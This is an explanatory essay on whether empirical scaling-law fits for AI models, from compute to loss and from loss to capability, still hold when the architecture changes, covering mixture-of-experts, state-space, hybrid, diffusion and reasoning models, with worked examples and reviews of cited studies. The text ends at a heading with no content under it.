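# Do safety-relevant empirical fits survive changes of AI architecture?

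## What the fits are and what counts as a new architecture

A scaling law is an equation that predicts how good an AI model will be from the resources used to train it. Researchers train and measure a series of small models, estimate the equation's constants from those measurements, and use the resulting equation, called a fit, to predict how good untrained models will be. Laboratories use fits to plan their largest training runs, and some proposed safety rules use numbers taken from fits.

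When a new model has a different design from the models that supplied the constants, the practical question is whether those constants still hold and, if not, how much of the fit survives. Most of the well-known constants come from dense transformers, and much of the industry has since moved to other designs. Lawmakers face a similar problem. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that AI laws in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China are largely based on the assumption that more pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) is the way to build more capable systems. Legal compute thresholds make sense on that assumption, but companies were already turning to models that reason at answer time.

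### Three kinds of fit

The best-studied fits predict a model's pretraining loss from its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) of text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded that DeepMind's existing model Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, was too large and trained on too little text for its compute. Guided by their fit, they used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most of the tests they ran, including by more than seven points on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge.

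A loss figure means little to anyone outside the field, so people also fit ability to loss or to benchmark scores. A capability index is one score estimated from many benchmarks. A statistical model places every AI model and every test on one scale of difficulty, so a model can get a score without taking every test. According to the reference notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic has used an index of this type in the evaluations under its safety policy. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* converts the index into a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), asks developers to agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. That decision would rest on a fit from loss to ability, because a common loss limit is only useful if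 a given loss implies roughly the same abilities in every developer's models.

Fits that predict refusal rate from the number of training examples concern a later stage. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and a developer has to decide how many examples to use before release. A model trained on too few will help with things it should not, while too many may make it decline harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. General laws for fine-tuning look much like the laws for pretraining. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) surveys one in which the loss falls with the number of fine-tuning examples, but which also includes a constant for what the model had already learned in pretraining. This constant is an obvious reason a fit might fail on a new architecture, because a model that starts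 fine-tuning with different prior knowledge or habits may not reach the same refusal rate from the same thousand examples.

### The standard equation

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the loss as

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the network's finite size, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. Together they make up the reducible loss. The exponents a and b set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow, and A and B set their scale.

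The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With these, the equation gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher's size and data and about 1.94 for Chinchilla's. The extra data accounts for all of that improvement, because the data term falls from 0.25 to 0.16 while the size term rises from 0.05 to 0.08. The differences are small in absolute terms, but Chinchilla's whole reducible loss, the part that more training can remove, is only about 0.25.

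Training compute C is roughly 6ND for a dense transformer. If a developer always splits a compute budget optimally between N and D, the equation simplifies to reducible loss equals a constant times C^-c, where c = ab/(a + b). The published constants give c = 0.154. On logarithmic axes this equation is a straight line, with its slope set by c, the scaling exponent for compute, and its height set by the multiplying constant, called the offset. The simpler equation also takes less compute to estimate. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) points out that fitting the equation in N and D requires near-best losses across a broad grid of model sizes and data amounts, while fitting the one in C requires only the best loss at each level of compute.

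When architectures differ, the form of the equation and the definition of the parameter count N both matter. The earlier law in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) has no floor term, so its exponents can't be compared directly with those of the later equation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tried three ways of counting the parameters of the Chinchilla models and found that the main results held under all three. This is reassuring for dense transformers, but the choice of N matters much more in other designs.

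### The architectures

A dense transformer passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every token draw on all earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token separately. Every token uses all the parameters, so N measures both the model's size and its work per token. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to learn from the error, hence the 6 in 6ND. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in detail for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were within about 10% of 6ND.

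A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward network with a set of separate networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Adding experts therefore increases the number of parameters but hardly changes the compute per token. Sparsity is the share of experts that are inactive on a given token, which is about 97% when 8 of 256 experts are active. N can now mean either the total number of parameters, which reflects how much the model can store, or the number active on each token, which reflects the compute per token. The formula 6ND gives the right training compute only if N is the active number. Some designs also have shared experts, which process every token.

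State-space models do not use attention. The model reads from left to right and carries a running summary of fixed size, called the state. At each token, it keeps part of the old state and mixes in something from the new token. The computation per token therefore stays the same however long the text is, while a transformer's attention needs more computation per token as the text grows. But a state-space model cannot go back and look up a detail missing from the state. In Mamba, the best-known design, the current token affects how much of the state the model keeps. State-space models are related to older recurrent networks such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading language architecture before the transformer. They have an N and a D, so a researcher can write the standard equation for them unchanged, but it has no symbol for the size of the state.

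Hybrid models combine the two mechanisms. Most layers carry a running summary and a few use attention, which gives the model some ability to retrieve exact earlier text and is more efficient than using attention in every layer. Jamba, which AI21 Labs released in 2024, has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers and is also a mixture-of-experts model. Hybrids like this are hard to interpret as evidence because, if a constant changes, researchers need separate runs to tell whether the state-space layers, the attention ratio or the experts caused the shift.

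Reasoning models can have exactly the same network layout as earlier models, but they differ in training and in how much computation they use to answer. Developers take a pretrained model and train it further, mostly by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), to write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. These models still belong in the comparison because they can disrupt a fit from loss to ability without affecting the fit from compute to loss. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so two models can have the same pretraining loss and very different abilities. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that the move to reasoning was worth about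 ten times more pretraining compute, at a considerably higher cost per answer. A forecast based only on pretraining compute would miss that gain.

### Four grades of transfer

A fit transfers, strictly speaking, when a fit made on one architecture predicts another within its stated error. Failures come in degrees, and the degrees differ a good deal in what they cost to repair:

1. Full transfer. All the constants hold, and the old equation predicts the new models with no new training runs.
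2. Offset shift. The floor and the exponents hold, and only the multiplying constants move. A few runs on the new architecture are enough to correct the fit.
3. Refit. The equation still has the right form, but every constant needs a new estimate, which means a new series of runs across sizes and amounts of data.
4. Breakdown. No choice of constants makes the equation fit, and researchers have to find new variables or a new form.

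Gundlach and colleagues tested a fairly mild change. They took a modern small transformer and put back four older components, including the original position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The compute exponent went from 0.093 to 0.089, and at the loss where they compared the two, the older recipe needed about 1.33 times more compute. They treat the exponents as practically equal, which seems fair because over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, the difference in exponents adds only a further factor of about 1.5 to the compute the older recipe needs.

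An offset shift can still change what a developer should do. Diffusion language models produce text by refining many positions over several passes instead of writing from left to right. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports exponents similar to those of ordinary models, but for a given budget it recommends 2.2 to 6.7 times more training data than the Chinchilla rule, with a correspondingly smaller model. The best split between N and D depends on the ratio of A to B as well as on the exponents, so a developer who kept the old split because the slopes matched would train too large a model on too little data.

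Whether a fit can be refitted or breaks down depends partly on what the designer varies. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, ran 446 experiments at Tencent. When they held the expert settings fixed and changed only total size and data, the loss followed the standard form with its own constants. Then they held total size fixed and raised the number of active parameters by making the experts larger and fewer. The loss fell at first and later rose. A term like A/N^a can only fall as N grows, so no refit can reproduce that curve. Their final equation has five variables: data, total parameters, active parameters, the number of active experts and the fraction of those that are shared. A developer who scales up a single expert layout may never need the last three variables.

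The same grades apply to the other two kinds of fit. If reasoning training added a fixed number of index points at every level of loss, that would be an offset shift, and one calibration would correct it. If the added points grew with scale, or with each year's improvements in training, that correction would go out of date.

### Exponent errors and offset errors

An example shows why the exponent is the main worry. Suppose two architectures have the same reducible loss at some level of compute, C0, and that this loss falls with an exponent of 0.05 for the first and 0.06 for the second. At 10,000 times C0, the first has 10,000^-0.05, or 63%, of its initial reducible loss left, and the second has 10,000^-0.06, or 58%. The second's reducible loss is therefore about 9% lower. To match it, the first needs 10,000^(0.06/0.05), or about 63,000, times C0, which is 6.3 times as much compute as the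 second used.

If both exponents are 0.05 and the second architecture's offset is 9% lower, the first again needs about 6.3 times as much compute to match it, but that factor is the same at C0, at 100 times C0 and at every other amount of compute.

| Compute of the second architecture | Exponents 0.05 and 0.06: gap in reducible loss | Exponents 0.05 and 0.06: extra compute for the first | Equal exponents, 9% lower offset: extra compute for the first |
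|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | none | 1× | 6.3× |
| 100 × C0 | 4.5% | 2.5× | 6.3× |
| 10,000 × C0 | 9% | 6.3× | 6.3× |
| 1,000,000 × C0 | 13% | 16× | 6.3× |

An offset error shows up in the first small experiment, and a forecaster can correct it by multiplying by a constant. An exponent error can't be detected at C0, and at 100 times C0 it is still only 4.5% of reducible loss, perhaps 0.01 in the total loss of a model like Chinchilla. The exponent error keeps growing beyond the range anyone has checked.

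Such comparisons usually use the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute an older method would need to match a newer one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives a single value of 7.2 for the transformer over other architectures, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. A single value fully describes the gain only if the exponents are equal. Gundlach and colleagues let the gain vary with compute, and in their runs an LSTM had an exponent of 0.067 against the transformer's 0.093. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29-fold at 2.5. None of their models had more than 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation is fragile. They estimated that all the innovations they counted gave a total gain of 3,360-fold at 2023 levels of compute. When they changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the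 loss at 10^16 operations at its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

Fitted constants can also change when the architecture stays the same. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original Chinchilla data points from a published figure and refitted the same equation, getting E = 1.82, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. The Chinchilla team confirmed that the original optimizer had stopped too early. Rounding the original b from 0.2849 to 0.28 alone inflated the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The old constants implied an optimal ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used for Chinchilla. The new constants also give a compute exponent of about 0.178 instead of 0.154, though some of that increase is linked to the higher floor, E.

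Better optimization does not remove the problem entirely. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published series of training runs and searched for constants that fit the data at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest compute in each series. Depending on the series, the most and least optimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted was needed to reach a given loss. Part of that spread came from imperfect optimization, but on synthetic data, two fits within 1% of the best possible score still differed by a factor of about 75.

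The 6.3-fold difference in the worked example, after a 10,000-fold extrapolation, is smaller than any of these. Two curves extrapolated from small runs are therefore weak evidence about whether a new architecture has changed the exponent. Training both architectures at the larger scale is a much better test, but far more expensive.

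## The view that data sets the constants

One view is that the exponent depends on the training data and the task, such as predicting the next word, and that the architecture affects only the offset. If this is right, a new architecture could not change the exponent, and that expensive test would be unnecessary.

### Experiments with shared exponents

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017) trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large portions of a dataset, choosing the best model size for each portion. Error fell as a power of the amount of data. The exponents differed widely between tasks, from about 0.07 for word prediction to about 0.3 for speech, but hardly at all between model designs for the same task.

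For word prediction, the exponent was 0.0656, to within 1%, for two-layer LSTMs, four-layer LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, which process a sequence quite differently from LSTMs. The four-layer LSTM was about 1.5% less accurate than the two-layer one. Two speech recognizers with very different internals shared an exponent of 0.299. Changing the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, lowered a character model's error by about 5% but moved its exponent only from 0.0936 to 0.0954. The choice of error measure changed the exponent much more. For image classifiers, it was 0.309 when only the model's top guess counted and 0.488 when any of its top five did.

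Translation experiments at Google included transformers. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, trained three designs of about 300 million parameters each to translate English into German, on up to 512 million sentence pairs. One was an encoder-decoder transformer, which reads the source sentence with one network and writes the translation with another. Another was a decoder-only transformer, the layout of GPT models, and the last was a hybrid with a transformer encoder and an LSTM decoder. They fitted the equation

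L = M(1/D + K)^p

where D is the number of sentence pairs in millions, M is the offset, p is the exponent and K reflects the limit that the model's fixed size imposes. A single exponent, p = 0.285, fitted all three designs. When data are scarce, K hardly matters, and a design with a higher M needs more data by a constant factor, (M1/M2)^(1/p), to reach the same loss.

| Design | M | K | Extra data needed compared with decoder-only, when data are scarce | Loss with unlimited data |
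|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only | 1.817 | 0.110 | none | 0.97 |
| Encoder-decoder | 1.969 | 0.057 | 33% | 0.87 |
| Transformer-LSTM hybrid | 2.011 | 0.078 | 43% | 0.97 |

The last two columns, calculated from the fitted constants, show that more than the offset changed. The decoder-only model learns most from a small dataset, but the encoder-decoder has a lower K and overtakes it at roughly ten million sentence pairs. A developer who compared the two on a few million pairs and assumed a constant gap would pick the wrong one for a large dataset, at least at this model size. The shared exponent is also based on a narrower range of data than it looks. By the same constants, model size starts to limit the loss at between 9 and 18 million pairs, so p alone sets the slope over only about an 18- to 35-fold increase in data.

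Bansal and colleagues also varied the data. Filtering a noisy web dataset left the exponent at about 0.28, and adding random errors to a clean dataset left it close to that. Replacing human translations with back-translations, in which a model translates real German sentences into English, lowered the exponent from 0.27 to just under 0.2. Using a larger model to make the translations improved the other constants but not the exponent. This is good evidence that data can change an exponent, though the view gives no rule for predicting which changes to the data will do so. If a new generation of models combines a new architecture with more machine-written training text, a change in the exponent could come from the text.

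Both studies measured exponents for data, while most forecasts use compute. In the word-prediction experiments, the best model size grew with dataset size D as D^0.69 for the two-layer LSTM and the highway network, and as D^0.78 for the four-layer LSTM. If compute is proportional to parameters times data, a shared data exponent of 0.0656 gives compute exponents of about 0.039 and 0.037, respectively. Architectures with the same data exponent can therefore have slightly different compute exponents.

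### The argument from the dimension of the data

One explanation for why the data would determine an exponent starts from an approximation problem. Suppose a smooth function depends on d numbers, each between 0 and 1. A model approximates it by dividing the input space into small cubes of side s and fitting a linear function inside each.

1. Filling the space takes N = s^-d cubes.
2. Inside a cube, the function departs from its linear approximation by an amount proportional to s^2, so the squared error is proportional to s^4.
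3. Since s = N^(-1/d), the loss is proportional to N^(-4/d).

With d = 10, halving the side length of the cubes takes 1,024 times as many cubes and cuts the loss 16-fold. With d = 50, the same reduction in loss takes about 10^15 times as many.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, apply this to neural networks. The number of parameters replaces the number of cubes, because networks of ReLU units, a common and simple kind of artificial neuron, compute functions made of linear pieces. The intrinsic dimension d is the number of independent, task-relevant ways the data vary, and it is far smaller than the number of pixels in an image or words in a document. The reducible part of a language model's loss shrinks at the same rate as the squared error.

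A similar argument covers the amount of data. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) considers a large model that fits all of its D training examples exactly. The distance from a new input to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(-1/d). If the model and the true function are both smooth, they cannot differ much at the new input, so the loss falls at least as fast as D^(-1/d), and typically as D^(-4/d) if the model is an accurate piecewise linear approximation of the function.

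The prediction works well when researchers control d. Both teams trained networks to imitate a randomly generated "teacher" network with a chosen number of inputs, and the exponents closely matched 4/d. The prediction fits real data less well. For GPT-type language models, the known parameter exponent of 0.076 implies a d of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured a d of at least 90 inside the networks. This is consistent with their theory because they treat 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent, but such a loose bound can't forecast much. On standard image datasets, Bahri and colleagues found the match "less clear".

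The derivations also assume that the learner is smooth, uses its parameters to divide the data more and more finely, and reduces the data to the same d whatever its design. Sharma and Kaplan predict that architecture matters only through d, but they allow that d may depend on the architecture, and they left measurements of both d and the exponent across different designs to later work. In the experiments of Bahri and colleagues, the data exponent differed between networks trained on the same data. It rose with the width of the network up to a critical width, and networks that learned their own internal features scaled noticeably better than networks with random ones. The dimension argument therefore supports only the claim that architectures should share an exponent if they extract the same structure from the data, which is weaker than what the view needs.

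### The argument from the frequency of skills

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead assume that a model learns many separate skills and facts, each of which it either has or lacks. Some are useful all the time, but most are rarely useful. They assume that the k-th most common skill matters for a share of predictions proportional to k^-(1+a). A model that has learned the n most common skills still incurs loss on the others, whose shares add up to roughly n^-a, up to a constant factor. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, and reducible loss falls as N^-a. For data, they assume that a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, so loss falls with the amount of data at a lower exponent, a/(1+a).

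They built an artificial dataset of 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law, and networks trained on it behaved as predicted. The loss on each puzzle dropped suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly. For real text they used Pythia, a family of open language models. Its parameter exponent was 0.083 after they left out the largest model, which did not fit the trend. That exponent implies that skill frequencies should fall with a slope of 1.083. Grouping predictions by how they affect the model's parameters gave a slope of about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The two slopes agree within that error, but a slope of 1.24 would imply an exponent of 0.24, almost three times the measured one, so this is not a strong test.

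Architecture can most easily matter in this account through the assumption that every skill takes equal capacity. Suppose a new design needs twice as many parameters for every skill. It then learns half as many skills at any size, and with an exponent of 0.083 its reducible loss is about 6% higher at every size, so the offset changes but the exponent does not. Now suppose instead that rarer skills need more parameters, with the k-th skill taking a number proportional to k^0.2. The number of skills learned then grows as N^(1/1.2), and the exponent drops to 0.069. A state-space model might behave like this if rare skills depend more than common ones on exact recall of earlier text. Michaud and colleagues also assume that models learn skills independently of each other and strictly in order of frequency. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete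 pieces.

### Recent work on where exponents come from

Neither explanation had predicted a language model's exponent from measurements of text alone. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, did so for the data exponent, using two properties of the training text. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^-β. The uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, falls toward its floor as n^-γ. With D training tokens, random noise in the observed correlations is about D^(-1/2), so a model can only detect correlations up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2β)). Substituting that distance for n in n^-γ gives a reducible loss proportional to D^(-γ/(2β)).

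On TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, the measured values γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 predict an exponent of 0.185. On Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Transformers in the styles of GPT-2 and LLaMA (Meta's open model family) followed these predictions well, with no constant adjusted to fit. This is the best evidence for the view so far, because the predictions came from the text and could easily have been wrong.

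This view still depends on the model learning to use the context within reach faster than additional data extends that reach, an assumption that Cagnetta and colleagues describe as clearly architecture-dependent. They expect shallow networks to fail this condition and suggest that state-space models may meet it. When they checked their estimate of γ with Mamba, it agreed with the transformers, which confirms that γ describes the text but doesn't show that Mamba's own loss falls at the predicted rate. The experiments also covered dependencies over only a few tens of tokens, where a fixed-size state is unlikely to be much of a handicap.

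Liu and Gore's *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) offers a rival explanation for fixed exponents, arguing that they come from general features of how today's models work. One is softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, which slows learning in a characteristic way once predictions become confident. Liu and Gore derive exponents of 1/3 for parameters, 1/3 for data and 1/6 for compute. Their compute exponent (0.167) lies between the values implied by the original Chinchilla constants (0.154) and the corrected ones (0.178). However, they had to leave out the Chinchilla runs with the least data, and their evidence on width and depth is thinner than that on training time.

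The two accounts mostly agree about new architectures but disagree about new datasets, where Liu and Gore expect the exponent to stay the same. Liu and Gore expect mixture-of-experts models to change only the offsets, provided the underlying mechanisms survive. A design that removed one of those mechanisms could have a different exponent on the same data. State-space models are hard to classify because they drop attention's softmax but normally keep the output softmax.

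Liu and Gore also suggest how both accounts could be right. Exponents may depend on the data early in training, when predictions are still vague, and lie between about 0.14 and 0.19. Later in training, they may steepen to about 1/3. If so, a small run could give the wrong exponent for a large one even when the architecture stays the same.

Experiments on image classifiers support a weaker kind of transfer. D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri (2025), in *Implicit Bias Produces Neural Scaling Laws in Learning Curves*, found laws of the same form in convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers, but the exponents depended on details such as the training algorithm. Of the four grades, this would be a refit. The paper attributes the laws to the kind of solution that gradient-based training favours, which is a property of the learner.

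### What would refute the view

If this view is right, when an old and a new architecture are trained on the same data, the factor by which one needs more data than the other should stay the same at every loss. If both are well tuned and that factor keeps growing as the loss falls, the exponents differ and the view is wrong for that pair. Gundlach and colleagues measured a growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs, which looks like such a case.

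Those who hold the view have two replies to results like this. The first is that the models were poorly tuned. When the word models of Hestness and colleagues began to fall behind the trend on larger datasets, increasing the batch size and the learning rate usually closed much of the gap. The reply is reasonable, since settings chosen for small models can easily hold back large ones, but if every divergence counts as bad tuning, no evidence could count against the view. Tuning can also move a fitted exponent in either direction. In the translation experiments, choosing the best dropout rate (the share of units switched off at random during training) for each dataset size changed the exponent from 0.27 to 0.23 with no change of architecture.

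The other reply is that the range of scale is too narrow, so that noise or the start of a curve is mistaken for a different slope. Bansal and colleagues found that loss varied by up to 2% across repeated runs on small datasets, and that this much noise gave the fitted exponent a standard deviation of 0.02 in a simulation. But noise of this size can hide a real difference as easily as it can create a false one. If two designs start level and have exponents of 0.285 and 0.265, then after a 1,000-fold increase in data, the one with the smaller exponent needs about 1.7 times as much data to match the other's loss. A single set of runs like those of Bansal and colleagues could miss that difference. They also say they do not know whether their result would hold for very different classes of architecture.

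## The view that the constants can be refitted cheaply

A less demanding view is that a new architecture may change the exponent but not the form of the equation, so a developer can train a few small models of the new design, estimate the constants again and carry on forecasting. Most changes of architecture would then be offset shifts or refits, and breakdowns would be rare. Even a breakdown can be temporary, because researchers can add variables to the scaling law, as they have for mixture-of-experts models, and developers can refit the new law in the same way. The cost of refitting depends on how precisely a few small runs can determine the constants and, for measures of ability, on how much different models have in common.

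### A refit from two runs

Suppose the old architecture had a compute exponent of 0.05. A developer trains two models of a new architecture and finds a reducible loss of 0.90 at some level of compute, C0, and 0.70 at 100 times C0. The new exponent is

c = ln(0.90/0.70) / ln(100) = 0.0546

The developer wants to forecast a run at a million times C0.

| Compute | Reducible loss with the old exponent | Reducible loss with the new exponent |
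|---|---|---|
| C0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 100 × C0 | 0.715 | 0.700 |
| 10,000 × C0 | 0.568 | 0.544 |
| 1,000,000 × C0 | 0.451 | 0.423 |

The final gap is equivalent to about a threefold difference in compute. With the old exponent, the developer would expect to need 3.5 million times C0 to reach a reducible loss of 0.423. Refitting is attractive because the two small runs that correct this forecast use about one ten-thousandth as much compute as the large one.

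The second measurement is the weak point. At 100 times C0, the old exponent predicts 0.715, only 2% above the measured 0.70, so a 2% measurement error could hide a real change in the exponent or create a false one. If the true value is within 2% of 0.70, the exponent is between 0.050 and 0.059 and the forecast is between 0.40 and 0.45. Moving from one end of that forecast range to the other would take about nine times the compute. A third run at 10,000 times C0 would help, because the old and refitted curves are 4% apart there, and it would use only 1% as much compute as the large run.

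Two runs also can't determine the floor, offset and exponent together. With the original Chinchilla floor of 1.69, the total losses in the example are 2.59 and 2.39. With the floor of 1.82 that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, the same totals give an exponent of 0.065. Changing the floor therefore moves the exponent more than twice as much as changing the architecture did.

### Borrowing constants from other families

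One way to refit the constants with few runs is to take some of them from existing models. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to losses from 485 published models. These models come from more than 40 families, each a set of models that differ only in size and amount of training data, and include some state-space, hybrid and mixture-of-experts models.

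Separate fits to each family often gave very different values for all five constants of the standard equation. These differences may matter less for transfer than their size suggests, because A and a moved together across families, and in most families so did B and b. A change in A can largely cancel a change in a over the sizes that people have trained, so families with very different constants may still have similar curves.

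Choshen and colleagues tested this by fixing A and a, the constants for model size, at values published for other models. They then estimated the remaining constants from the losses recorded during a single training run in the new family. For OLMo, an open model family, they used checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model to predict the loss of the seven-billion model with an error below 1%. For OPT, an older open family from Meta, predictions for the 175-billion model were off by 37%, 25% and 15% when they started from models with 8.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. The difference in size can't fully explain the larger errors, because OPT's largest model is about six times the size of its 30-billion model, while the larger OLMo model is seven times the size of the smaller one. For comparison, assuming that the largest model would be no better than the best small one gave an average error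 of 18% across families.

The method also failed for T5-Pile, the encoder-decoder family in the collection. This fits the idea that borrowing works only between similar architectures, but one family is weak evidence for it.

Choshen and colleagues consider an error of about 4% to be the best a scaling law can usually achieve. Repeated runs of one design with different random seeds can differ by up to 3.5% in loss, and they found that researchers rarely adopt a change that improves loss by less than 4%. This standard is sensible for choosing between two designs but poor for forecasting compute. In the worked example, with a floor of 1.69, a loss forecast 4% too high at a million times C0 would be wrong by a factor of about 28 in compute. The 3.5% seed variation is an upper limit, but even a tenth of it would be more than half the difference between the two exponents' predictions at 100 times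 C0.

They advise training about five models, which can be small, and using the losses from all of each run except the first 10 billion tokens. For OPT and Pythia, leaving out those early losses cut errors from above 15% to between 4% and 10%. A developer can also train the target model for up to 30% of its planned run and extrapolate. This avoids borrowing constants for size but takes a lot of compute.

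### Choosing and fitting the runs

Which small models a developer trains can matter as much as how many. Many published series use the same ratio of training tokens to parameters throughout, often the 20 associated with Chinchilla. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, explain why such runs can't separate the effect of size from the effect of data. If D = 20N and the exponents a and b are equal, the reducible loss is

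(A + B/20^a) / N^a

and the runs reveal only the sum in brackets. With both exponents at 0.3, for example, A = 400 and B = 400 give the same loss at every size as A = 200 and B = 891. At 200 tokens per parameter, however, the second pair predicts a reducible loss 21% lower. Real exponents are usually close instead of exactly equal, which leaves A and B barely determined.

Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters on five collections of text. In 97.3% of comparisons, fits to runs that varied data independently of model size predicted unseen models better than fits to runs confined to 12 fixed ratios of data to size. Of the 24 published designs they examined, 13 varied the ratio too little to pass a test for well-determined constants. Most of those missed by a modest margin, so their fits are still usable near the ratios they covered. But a developer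 moving to a new architecture may have to predict well outside that range, because the best ratio can change, as it did for diffusion language models. Varying the ratios adds little compute to a refit.

The fitting can still go wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that the confidence intervals published with the original Chinchilla constants were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, when the team had probably run fewer than 500. Mlodozeniec and Frei refitted four series of runs and found that a standard search for the best constants ended with a fitting error 2% to 180% above the minimum. Their algorithm guarantees a result close to the minimum and gives the range of predictions from all fits that are nearly as good. For a safety rule, that range would be more useful than a single refitted curve, because a regulator could see whether a limit falls inside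 it.

### Capability factors shared across families

Refitting the loss is only part of the job if the aim is to forecast what a model can do. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed a way to reuse most of a fit from compute to ability across model families. It needs no new training runs, because it relies on the benchmark scores of public models. It has three steps:

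1. Reduce the benchmark scores to a few capability factors. Ruan and colleagues took 77 pretrained models from 21 families, with scores on eight standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. Principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sums of scores along which models differ most, gave one factor that explained nearly 80% of the variation. Three factors explained about 97%. The first is roughly overall ability, the second emphasizes mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming.
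2. Relate each factor S to training compute C within each family, as S = t·log C + u. The constants t and u belong to the family and describe how efficiently it turns compute into ability. For the first factor, this line explained more than 90% of the variation within a family.
3. Relate the factors to the score on some other task, using an S-shaped logistic curve: score = 1/(1 + e^-(w·S + v)). The weights w and the constant v depend on the task but are the same for every family.

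The third step matters most when the architecture changes. If w and v still hold, the developer only has to estimate t and u, which can be done from a few small models' scores on the standard benchmarks. These two constants account for everything specific to the new design, its data and its training recipe. They also make it possible to compare families by calculating how much compute a model from Meta's Llama 2 family would have needed to match a given model.

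*Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the refit further. It assumes that all families share the same slopes and differ only in their intercept for each skill, so one model is enough to fit a new family. In tests on 12 benchmarks with data from 30 families, it was competitive with the other scaling laws compared. The results of Ruan and colleagues give some reason to doubt the assumption. Microsoft's Phi models, which train heavily on synthetic text, and the code-focused DeepSeek-Coder models began to benefit from step-by-step reasoning prompts at lower compute than other families did, but then improved more slowly, and a different intercept can't account for both differences.

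Ruan and colleagues fitted their method on 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2 model and used it to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. The capability factors predicted scores much better than training compute did on four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, meaning that the ability to do them seemed to appear suddenly at a certain scale. The method also accurately predicted the results of GPT-4 and Claude 2 from considerably weaker models on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model has to act over many steps. A well-chosen set of 12 models gave nearly the same curves as all 47, while randomly chosen sets did much worse.

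They had also published their fitted equations in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions held up well on the emergent tasks. They were somewhat off for mathematics problems without step-by-step reasoning, but still better than predictions from compute. The new models included the mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek V2 and the hybrid Jamba, but those are too few to show whether w and v survive a change of architecture.

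These tests are also easier than a real forecast. To predict GPT-4's score on agent tasks, Ruan and colleagues used GPT-4's own scores on the standard benchmarks, so the model already had to exist. Their result is good evidence that the third step carries over from weaker models to stronger ones, but it shows little about whether a developer could have predicted GPT-4's capability factors before training it, which would require accurate values of t and u. Maia Polo and colleagues try to predict larger models in advance, so their results are more relevant to planning.

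### Later tests of the shared structure

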